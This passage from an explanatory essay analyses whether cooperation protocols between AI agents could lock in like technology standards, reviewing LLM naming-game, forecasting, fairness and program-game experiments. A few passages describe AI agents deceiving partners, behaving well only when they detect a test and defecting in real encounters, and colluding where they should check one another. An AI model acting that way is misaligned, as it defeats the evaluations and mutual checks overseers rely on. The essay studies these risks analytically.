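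Centola and colleagues explain the sharp threshold with a model in which people choose the name that would have earned them most with the partners they remember. Suppose everyone remembers 12 partners and switches if at least seven of them used the new name. If a committed minority of 15% uses the new name, a given person would remember seven or more such partners by chance about once in 1,500 occasions, compared with about once in 70 for a minority of 25%. Each convert then exposes others to the new name, which makes further conversions more likely.

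They stress that 25% is not universal. In their model, shorter memories make a convention easier to overturn. If a person remembers three partners and a 25% minority uses the new name, most of those partners will have used it about 16% of the time. Llama 3.1 agents remembered only five encounters, yet 10 of 24 had to be committed before the group gave up M. This suggests that the agents were not simply following the majority of their recent partners.

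A convention can therefore be fragile even if no single agent gains by leaving it. However, when five committed agents out of 24 begin to use a new letter, each meets another of the five in 4 of 23 encounters and loses about 24 points per encounter on average, compared with a gain of 100 under the old convention. Since neither letter earns more points in the end, only someone with an outside reason would accept this loss, such as a sponsor that profits from the new convention or an attacker who wants to disrupt the group.

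### The dispute over training data

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that the models had formed conventions spontaneously. The models' training data probably includes books and papers on coordination games, so they may have been reproducing that material. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules and asked each ten times what the game resembled, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did.

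Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation kept only the last matched word, which made further matches on it trivial. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, first posted in June 2025, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli defended this as a standard part of the naming game. They added that agreement between two agents does not guarantee agreement in a group, because different pairs may first match on different words, and the group would stay divided if they all kept those words.

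Their answer on training data begins with a similar point. They asked models whether the prompt described one opponent or a population, and the models always answered one opponent. A model that misreads the prompt this way is unlikely to be following a remembered account of how populations converge. Such an account also wouldn't explain why a committed minority can reverse the outcome, or why Llama 3.1 abandoned Q while the other models kept it.

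The reply makes it unlikely that the models were reproducing a memorized outcome. But they could still have learned from training data to repeat whatever worked last time, and that habit may have helped produce the conventions. This matters little for the lock-in argument, because agents in real use will have learned the same habits.

It matters whether agents reach agreement by adjusting to one another or by starting with the same favourite. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with 12 small models that anyone can download. Groups of 24 agents chose among ten names, and ten of the models formed conventions. In five of these, the agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first 20 encounters. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, these five models took 75 to 129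 encounters to form a convention, instead of 50, the fewest the test could detect. They still settled on the same name, so the agents had a common favourite but also needed to adjust to some extent.

Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, and the agents in their Q and M test initially favoured neither letter. When the whole alphabet was available, however, Llama 3 groups always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. Copies of one model may therefore agree on a protocol almost immediately because they share the same preferences. Agents built on different models may have different preferences, but neither team tested groups that mixed models.

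### Other models and other conventions

Bin Tareaf did not find the human threshold in his models either. He could estimate a threshold for seven of them. A committed minority of 20% was enough to overturn the convention in two, and the other five required 30% or more. In two further models, no minority he tried, up to 40%, overturned the convention. These thresholds are rough because each is the smallest tested minority that succeeded at least half the time.

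The results also depended on details of the prompt that should not matter. Each agent had a short description of its character. A model called Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when this description was a sentence, but in none when it was a table. Bin Tareaf notes that none of this establishes how the most advanced models behave.

In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), much the same team as in the first experiment, measured thresholds for many more pairs of conventions. They used four newer open models and a mathematical approximation for large populations, which reproduced the thresholds in their simulations. In one set of eight words, a committed minority of 3% could move a population of DeepSeek agents from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. For a different pair, the thresholds in the two directions were 21% and 29%. Some changes happened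 without any committed agents, and others were impossible with any number of them.

The available alternatives can also weaken a convention. In a population of Qwen agents, replacing one word with another directly took a committed group of 17%. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third word, which weakened the old convention, and then switching to its target word. If the group switched too late, the third word became the convention instead. Fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate convention needed less total commitment than the direct route.

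A very large population may not settle on a single convention. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) cites work by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia in which language models agreed on an arbitrary choice only in groups below a certain size, and that size varied by model.

All the letters in the naming game earn the same reward, so these experiments do not test premise 4, that an early leader may be worse than an available alternative. Flint and colleagues acknowledge that real alternatives often differ in value, and that real systems mix different models. As in Katz and Shapiro's market, a worse standard that everyone already uses survives only if its network advantage outweighs the gap in quality. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) states this condition for any number of standards. In the naming game, an agent that abandons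 the shared letter while others keep it loses 150 points per encounter. A better letter would attract that agent only if it earned more than 150 extra points regardless of the partner's choice.

A smaller improvement would still make a bad convention easier to overturn, but perhaps not by much. If a match on the new letter earned 120 points instead of 100, an agent would do best to switch when it expected at least 47% of its partners to use that letter, compared with 50% if both letters earned the same. The threshold would fall to 25% only if a match on the new letter earned 400 points.

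### Fifty agents and a conference

Agents in the naming game react to past encounters, whereas buyers in Katz and Shapiro's model have to predict how many others will join. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested whether GPT-5 agents predict well enough for their expectations to come true. Each of 50 agents decided whether to attend an imaginary conference. An agent that attended would receive

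θ + βN − p

where θ is what the conference is worth to that agent by itself, N is the number of other agents who attend, β is the benefit from each of them, and p is the price. The values of θ ran from 0 to 49, one for each agent. The network effect was weak in half of the experiments (β = 0.25) and strong in the other half (β = 0.75).

Liu and colleagues illustrate the equilibrium with six people whose values of θ are 1 to 6, a β of 0.5 and a price of 4.4. If the four people with the highest θ attend, the one with θ = 3 gets 3 + 0.5 × 3 − 4.4 = 0.1, so attending is just worthwhile. The person with θ = 2 would get 2 + 0.5 × 4 − 4.4 = −0.4 and stays away. So if everyone expects four people to attend, four will.

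The GPT-5 agents' forecasts were too close to the middle. They expected too few attendees at low prices, when nearly everyone should have come, and too many at high prices. When agents had no history, their root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, was 6.7 attendees under the weak network effect and 14.0 under the strong one.

Part of this difference may reflect the game rather than the agents' reasoning. A one-point rise in price reduces equilibrium attendance by 1/(1 − β), which is about 1.3 people under the weak network effect and 4 under the strong one. An agent that misjudged the effect of the price by the same amount in both games would make an error three times as large under the strong network effect.

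Other groups played six rounds at changing prices and could see a short, medium or long history of earlier rounds. Prices rose steadily, fell steadily, swung from an extreme towards the middle, or swung from the middle towards the extremes. The table gives the typical error with the shortest and the longest history.

| Price path | Weak effect, short history | Weak effect, long history | Strong effect, short history | Strong effect, long history |
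|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rising** | 6.2 | 2.2 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| **Falling** | 9.0 | 2.5 | 17.2 | 5.0 |
| **Swinging towards the middle** | 15.9 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 13.9 |
| **Swinging towards the extremes** | 17.2 | 4.3 | 18.7 | 9.1 |

A longer history always helped, and forecasts were most accurate after prices had moved steadily in one direction. A short history was often worse than none. Under the strong network effect, agents that faced falling prices and saw only the previous round made an error of 17.2, compared with 14.0 for agents without any history.

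The game does not test how agents choose between rival standards, because there is only one conference and apparently only one equilibrium at each price. Each further attendee values the conference by itself one point less than the one before, but gains only 0.25 or 0.75 points from the presence of one more person. The gain never makes up for the loss, so attendance stops at a definite point. (If attendees count themselves in N, a few neighbouring numbers can be equilibria at the same price, such as 17 to 20 attendees at a price of 44.99 under the strong effect.)

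With a larger β, expectations would decide the outcome. If β were 1.5 and the price 60, even the keenest agent would stay at home if it expected nobody else to attend, because it would get 49 − 60 = −11. But if all 50 attended, the least keen would get 1.5 × 49 − 60 = 13.5. Full attendance and no attendance would both be equilibria, as in a market where either of two standards could win if all buyers expected it to.

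The experiment does suggest how agents might behave in such a market. If they expect recent trends to continue, they could conclude from an early lead that the leader will win, even if the lead arose by chance. This would support premise 2, but testing that premise would require an experiment with at least two equilibria.

### Costs and choices missing from the experiments

An agent in the naming game can change its convention without penalty by typing a different letter, but a developer who replaces a cooperation protocol may have to rewrite and test an agent or retrain its model. If an agent lost 500 points for changing letters, the change would be worthwhile only if the agent expected it to turn at least four future mismatches into matches. Conventions would then survive opposition from larger minorities than they did in these experiments.

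The agents in these experiments also chose their own conventions, while real developers may fix the protocol in an agent's code. All of a developer's agents would then behave like committed agents. A company that ran a quarter of the agents in a market might tip the rest to its protocol if the others were free to adapt. If every developer fixed the protocol, the agents would keep using the same protocols until developers decided to switch, however often the agents failed to cooperate.

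Agents in the naming game could not tell their partners apart, so they needed one letter that worked with everyone. An agent that reads its partner's A2A card before it acts could keep several protocols and choose the one that suits each partner. A new protocol could then spread from a few pairs of agents without first replacing the old one.

Finally, both agents benefited equally from matching letters, so neither had a reason to prefer one convention or to mislead the other agent. Developers' interests may conflict, and a protocol that suits one developer may put another's agents at a disadvantage.

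## How cooperation protocols differ from other standards

The letters in the naming game are all equally good. Suppose instead that AI agents share a cooperation protocol, X, and somebody designs a better one, Y. When two agents meet, they earn 3 points each if both use X and 3.5 each if both use Y. If one uses X and the other Y, they cannot verify each other, so they don't cooperate and earn 1 each.

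If agents meet at random and a share q of them uses Y, an agent on X scores 3(1 − q) + q = 3 − 2q on average, and an agent on Y scores 3.5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2.5q. An agent therefore gains by leaving X for Y only if q is more than 4/9, or about 44%. The first agent to leave loses 2 points at every meeting, so premise 3 of the lock-in argument holds: any single party that replaces the leading protocol loses more than it gains.

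Newcomers could instead support both protocols, using Y with one another and X with everyone else. Suppose this lowers their payoff by 0.1 points per meeting. If q is now the share of agents that support both, each of them earns 3.5q + 3(1 − q) − 0.1 = 2.9 + 0.5q, which is more than 3 once q passes 20%. The first adopter loses only 0.1 points per meeting, so a small subsidy could start the change. But agents that run only X still earn 3 points, so they lose nothing by staying with X.

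| Share of agents that support both | Agent with only X | Agent with both | Agent with only Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 3 | 2.9 | 1 |
| **20%** | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **50%** | 3 | 3.15 | 2.25 |
| **95%** | 3 | 3.375 | 3.375 |
| **100%** | 3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Dropping X benefits an agent only when more than 95% of agents support Y, so X could remain in use for a long time. Y still has better prospects than IPv6 had, because any two agents that support it immediately gain half a point from each other.

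An agent can support both protocols only if X permits it. The copy-only program does not, because adding support for Y would make the agent's text differ from its partners'. Some norms would also make it harder to support both. One of the nine plain-English strategies that Glass tested refused to share with any agent it classed as too generous towards exploiters. It rejected six of the other eight strategies, including four that would have shared with it. An agent that added a more lenient protocol might lose partners like this one.

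These thresholds all follow from illustrative payoffs, and a telephone standard with the same payoffs would have the same thresholds. Cooperation protocols may differ from telephone standards in who prefers which protocol, who tries to abuse it, what a converter can preserve and how hard it is to switch.

### Disagreement over terms

Everyone in the example would rather use Y, but real developers may agree that they need a common protocol and still prefer different ones. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) treats the release of an AI agent as a move in a game between developers. Even if the developers agree on what would count as a good outcome, the game can have several equilibria, and agents built for different equilibria may do very badly together. Clifton calls this the equilibrium selection problem.

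Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a harder case, in which developers also disagree about what is fair. In one of their games, two agents want to go to the same concert but have different tastes:

| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

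Bach gives the higher total, 5 points against 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off agent, who gets 2 points instead of 1. Tossing a coin gives the two agents 3 and 1.5 points on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another common standard of fairness. A developer could defend any of these choices, but if one agent insists on Bach and the other on Stravinsky, both get nothing.

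Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then had them play together. Agents from different training runs still cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where only one outcome counts as cooperation. In a repeated version of the concert game and in a game about collecting coins on a grid, they did slightly worse even when they had learned the same idea of fairness, and much worse when they had learned different ones. Some agents in the coin game mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

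More flexible agents did better. Each had a list of acceptable fairness rules and began with one. If its partner seemed to be following another rule, the agent picked again from its list. It punished only real defection. In the concert game, such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

However, a flexible agent can end up with the outcome it likes less. If the agent that prefers Bach accepts either concert and its partner accepts only Stravinsky, they go to Stravinsky and get 2 points each. If the first agent instead insists on Bach and its partner is flexible, the first agent gets 4 points and its partner gets 1. So each agent does best by being stubborn with a flexible partner, but if both are stubborn, both get nothing. An agent that supports two protocols runs the same risk, because it has to use whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

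Two agents that follow the same rule can also clash because they started from different beliefs, which Clifton calls the prior selection problem. Clifton's example is a threat. Suppose the target would lose 3 points by giving in and 10 if the other agent carried out the threat. The target should give in if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that the other agent is committed to the threat. If the threatener assumes that the target puts this chance at 50%, the threatener will commit. But if the target actually puts it at 20%, the target will refuse and the threatener will carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they shared an estimate, either the target would give in or the threatener would not commit.

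Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on how their agents should derive such estimates from shared data, at least for high-stakes encounters. Averaging the estimates that the agents report would not work, because the target would have a reason to understate its own.

Companies have long preferred different standards, as Sony and JVC did. They often settle these conflicts with money or, like the makers of 56K modems, with a compromise design, and developers of AI agents could do the same. But an agent can also mistake disagreement for cheating and retaliate, which may be a new problem and would make a mismatch more harmful than simple incompatibility. The evidence for this comes from small neural networks that could not discuss terms. It is a conjecture that the problem will persist among language models, which can ask their partners what they consider fair.

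Glass provides some evidence about which norm would win. He used the decisions a language model had made for his nine strategies to simulate a population in which successful strategies become more common. Of 2,000 random starting mixes, 79.6% ended with the norm that punishes indiscriminate givers, and the rest with the norm that protects them. The starting shares of the two strategies that embody these norms alone predicted the winner in 91% of cases.

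This supports premise 2, that an early lead depends partly on timing and chance, but gives little support to premise 4, that the early leader may be worse than an available alternative. Total welfare differed by only 0.3% between the two outcomes. The second outcome disappeared when about 11% of the strategies' authors cared about everyone's welfare, not only their own.

### Protocols that attract exploiters

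An agent can gain by abusing its partners' willingness to cooperate, whereas few people gain by sabotaging a keyboard layout. Suppose someone finds a way to pass X's checks and then defect. The exploiter earns 4 points each time it meets an honest user of X, and the victim gets 0. The exploit becomes more valuable as more agents use X, so the network effect attracts exploiters as well as honest users.

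A flaw of this kind undermines lock-in, but not helpfully, because it gives users of X much more reason to become exploiters than to leave for Y. A user who learns the trick and exploits honest users gains a point per meeting with them. If a share e of all agents are exploiters, an honest user of X earns 3(1 − e), while the first agent to use only Y earns 1, so an honest user does better by leaving only when more than two-thirds of agents are exploiters. Under these assumptions, cooperation under X could collapse before anyone had a reason to be the first to adopt Y.

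Dual support does not help if Y's only advantage is that it lacks X's flaw. Suppose two users of Y earn 3 points each, the same as two honest users of X. An exploiter can claim to know only X, so an agent that supports both gets 0 points from the meeting, just like an agent that supports only X. Supporting both lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points per meeting without protecting it. Attackers can use the same weakness to push two computers back to an old security protocol.

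Agents gain this protection only when they stop accepting X. By dropping X, an agent that supports both protocols gains 0.1 points at every meeting and another point at each meeting with an exploiter, but loses 2 points at each meeting with an honest agent that knows only X. Without exploiters, dropping X is a net gain once those honest agents make up less than 5% of the population. If exploiters make up 10% of the population, that threshold rises to 10%. Exploiters therefore hasten the end of an old protocol but do little to help a new one get started.

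Ordinary standards can also have security flaws, as the early internet protocols did. The users of a flawed cooperation protocol suffer the losses themselves, so their developers have a direct reason to repair it, whereas the harm from unencrypted web pages fell mostly on visitors. The developers may also be able to correct X without replacing it. The danger is greatest where exploitation is hard to notice or where a repair stops X from recognising unrepaired copies, as in the copy-only program.

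Experiments suggest that cooperative agents can limit how much others exploit them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, copies of the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other over ten rounds. In each round, a copy could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous one. Some copies were told to maximise their own score, others to do so without deception (the cooperative agents), and others to deceive where that would help. All three types scored best against the cooperative agents, so some exploitation occurred. But the cooperative agents' losses were moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

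Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate which types of agent would become more common. In a grid game about collecting coins, the agents that only maximised their own score took over from every starting mix. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. This again supports premise 2, and here one outcome is far more desirable than the other. The result comes from one model, two-player games and programs that were fully visible to their opponents.

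Duclaux and colleagues found a stronger tendency towards cooperation among eight simple programs that could read each other's code. Every population they simulated ended in full cooperation, and a version of FairBot was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium. None of the other programs could invade a population of only that version.

However, programs that cooperate too easily also survived in most of the simulated populations, including one that cooperates with everyone. These programs do as well as FairBot once the exploiters have died out. A protocol can therefore look safe just because nobody is attacking it, and developers may have little reason to adopt a stricter one until someone attacks.

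### Translating a commitment

Marro and Torr argue that agents can translate between almost any two message formats. The sentence "I will cooperate if you will" is easy to translate, but the recipient has the harder task of deciding whether to believe it, and the translation may not preserve the evidence needed to decide.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both agents can always swap a cooperative program for one that defects without their partner seeing a difference, the program game has no more cooperation than the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The partner's behaviour cannot depend on a change it doesn't see, so an agent gains by defecting. The result holds at least for equilibria where neither player chooses a program at random.

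The theorem implies that if a translator turns every promise into the same message, regardless of the program behind it, the sender can change the program without the recipient noticing. Cooperation then has to rest on something else, such as the recipient's trust in the translator. Past tests of the sender are not enough if the sender can tell a test from a real encounter, because it can cooperate during tests and defect in real encounters.

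Programs can cooperate with only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only the probability that its partner was running each possible program. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that this information removed. A program cooperated if, given these probabilities, its partner was likely enough to be one it would normally cooperate with.

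When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium at 47% transparency was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required a probability of only 50%, as little as 14% transparency was enough, or 7% when the information was about similarities in the programs' text instead of their behaviour. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

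Because these thresholds are so sharp, losing a little information in translation could end cooperation altogether. If transparency fell from 50% to 45% among the programs that required a probability of 80%, full cooperation would no longer be an equilibrium. The exact figures depend on the eight programs and would differ for real agents. Making the programs less demanding would not easily solve the problem, because exploiters can take advantage even of FairBot when it has to judge its partner from incomplete information. More transparency is not always desirable either, since cooperation between agents can be harmful if their job is to check one another.

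A translator could pass on the evidence as well as the promise, for example by sending the recipient the partner's source code. Formal analysis of arbitrary programs has a poor record. Glass recounts that in a 2013 tournament where programs could read each other's code, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models make reading a partner's code more practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes agents that act on what they infer a partner's code to mean, without a formal proof.

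Two experiments suggest that such inferences can be fairly reliable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models whether each of 239 programs would keep cooperating for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model answered correctly for 88% of the programs with the strategies' names hidden, and for 84% with nearly every name in the code scrambled. The models were from 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Glass had three models apply his written strategies to all 81 pairings, and any two models agreed on 94% to 98% of the decisions.

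An error rate of a few per cent may be acceptable for small transactions, but perhaps not if exploiters can learn which programs the reader misjudges. Reading a partner's code also shows only what it would do, not whether the partner is running it.

Agents can also cooperate without predicting each other's behaviour if somebody enforces a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, an agent always earns 1 point more by defecting. Suppose both agents sign a contract under which anyone who defects pays the other 1.5 points. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 points, while cooperating earns 3. Against a defector, defecting earns 1 point, since the two payments cancel out, while cooperating earns 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. Both agents should therefore cooperate, whatever programs they run.

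*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested four mechanisms for cooperation with six language models in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma. The mechanisms were contracts, mediators (third parties that act on behalf of the agents that delegate to them), repeated play, and a record of each partner's past behaviour. Without any mechanism, the models consistently defected in games they played only once. Contracts and mediators worked best. Cooperation through repeated play fell sharply when partners changed.

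Contracts and mediators weaken premise 1, that a cooperation protocol is worth more to an agent the more other agents use it, because two agents with different protocols can sign the same contract. But the network effect may then apply to the choice of mediator or enforcer instead. If a mediator cooperates on an agent's behalf only when the partner has delegated to it too, two agents that choose rival mediators of this kind will fail to cooperate, just as the copy-only program and FairBot do. Contracts similarly require both agents to accept the same enforcer and a way to pay. Courts and banks already provide enforcement and payment for companies, but it is unclear whether they could handle very small or very fast transactions between agents.

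Agents that meet often have less need for cooperation protocols. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, the programs analysed their partner's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. Each program played ten moves per round, so it could respond to what its partner had just done. Companies that deal with each other every day might also rely on responding to each other's behaviour, and use cooperation protocols only with strangers.

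### Switching costs

A developer can update thousands of agents overnight, whereas a typist needs weeks to learn a new keyboard. If a cooperation protocol is a short program, language models can also write its replacement. In the experiment with Kimi K2, only 9.9% of the programs written after the first round showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. Rewriting a program between rounds was evidently easy for these agents, which had no customers and no other software depending on the old version.

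Switching protocols may require agreement among only a few developers. In the opening example, each agent chose its protocol independently. Suppose instead that one developer runs a share m of all agents, and all other agents use only X. If the developer's agents support both protocols, they earn 3.5m + 3(1 − m) − 0.1 points on average, so the developer gains immediately if it runs more than 20% of all agents. Premise 3 then fails, because one party can profit by starting the change. Abandoning X is harder, and benefits the developer immediately only if it runs more than 80% of all agents. Several large developers could also set a common date for switching, as the Defense Department did for its network in 1983, but they would lack the Department's power to shut out those who ignored it.

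Switching may be much more expensive if the protocol is part of how a model has learned to behave. A developer cannot replace a trained disposition by editing a line of code, and retraining may change other behaviour. The flexible agents that Stastny and colleagues built could change their idea of fairness only because the researchers had prepared a policy for each fairness rule and a procedure for choosing between them. We can only guess how much it would cost to give a large language model a new disposition and test it thoroughly.

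Trust may also take time to rebuild. Suppose an agent switches to a new protocol, and partners cooperate with it only after 50 meetings without a defection. If it earns 1 point instead of 3 at each of those meetings, it loses 100 points by switching. Even if every partner already uses Y, the agent gains only 0.5 points per meeting after that, so it needs another 200 meetings to break even. The agent could avoid this loss entirely if partners accepted a proof about its code instead of a record of its behaviour.

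A company that switches protocols may be able to keep its reputation. Partners that trust the organisation behind a signed A2A card may not mind which protocol its agents use. An agent that supports both protocols can also keep earning 3 points under X while it builds a record under Y.

Partners can also lose trust in an agent whose protocol has not changed. Tewolde and colleagues cite research in which earlier language models were unusually forgiving in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and other studies in which models with stronger reasoning cooperated less. These studies used different games, so they do not establish a steady trend, but they suggest that replacing the model behind an agent could change how it treats its partners. Careful partners would then have to test the agent again even if it still used X. If they test agents after every major upgrade anyway, adding Y at the same time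 would take little extra work, and developers would have regular opportunities to leave an old protocol.
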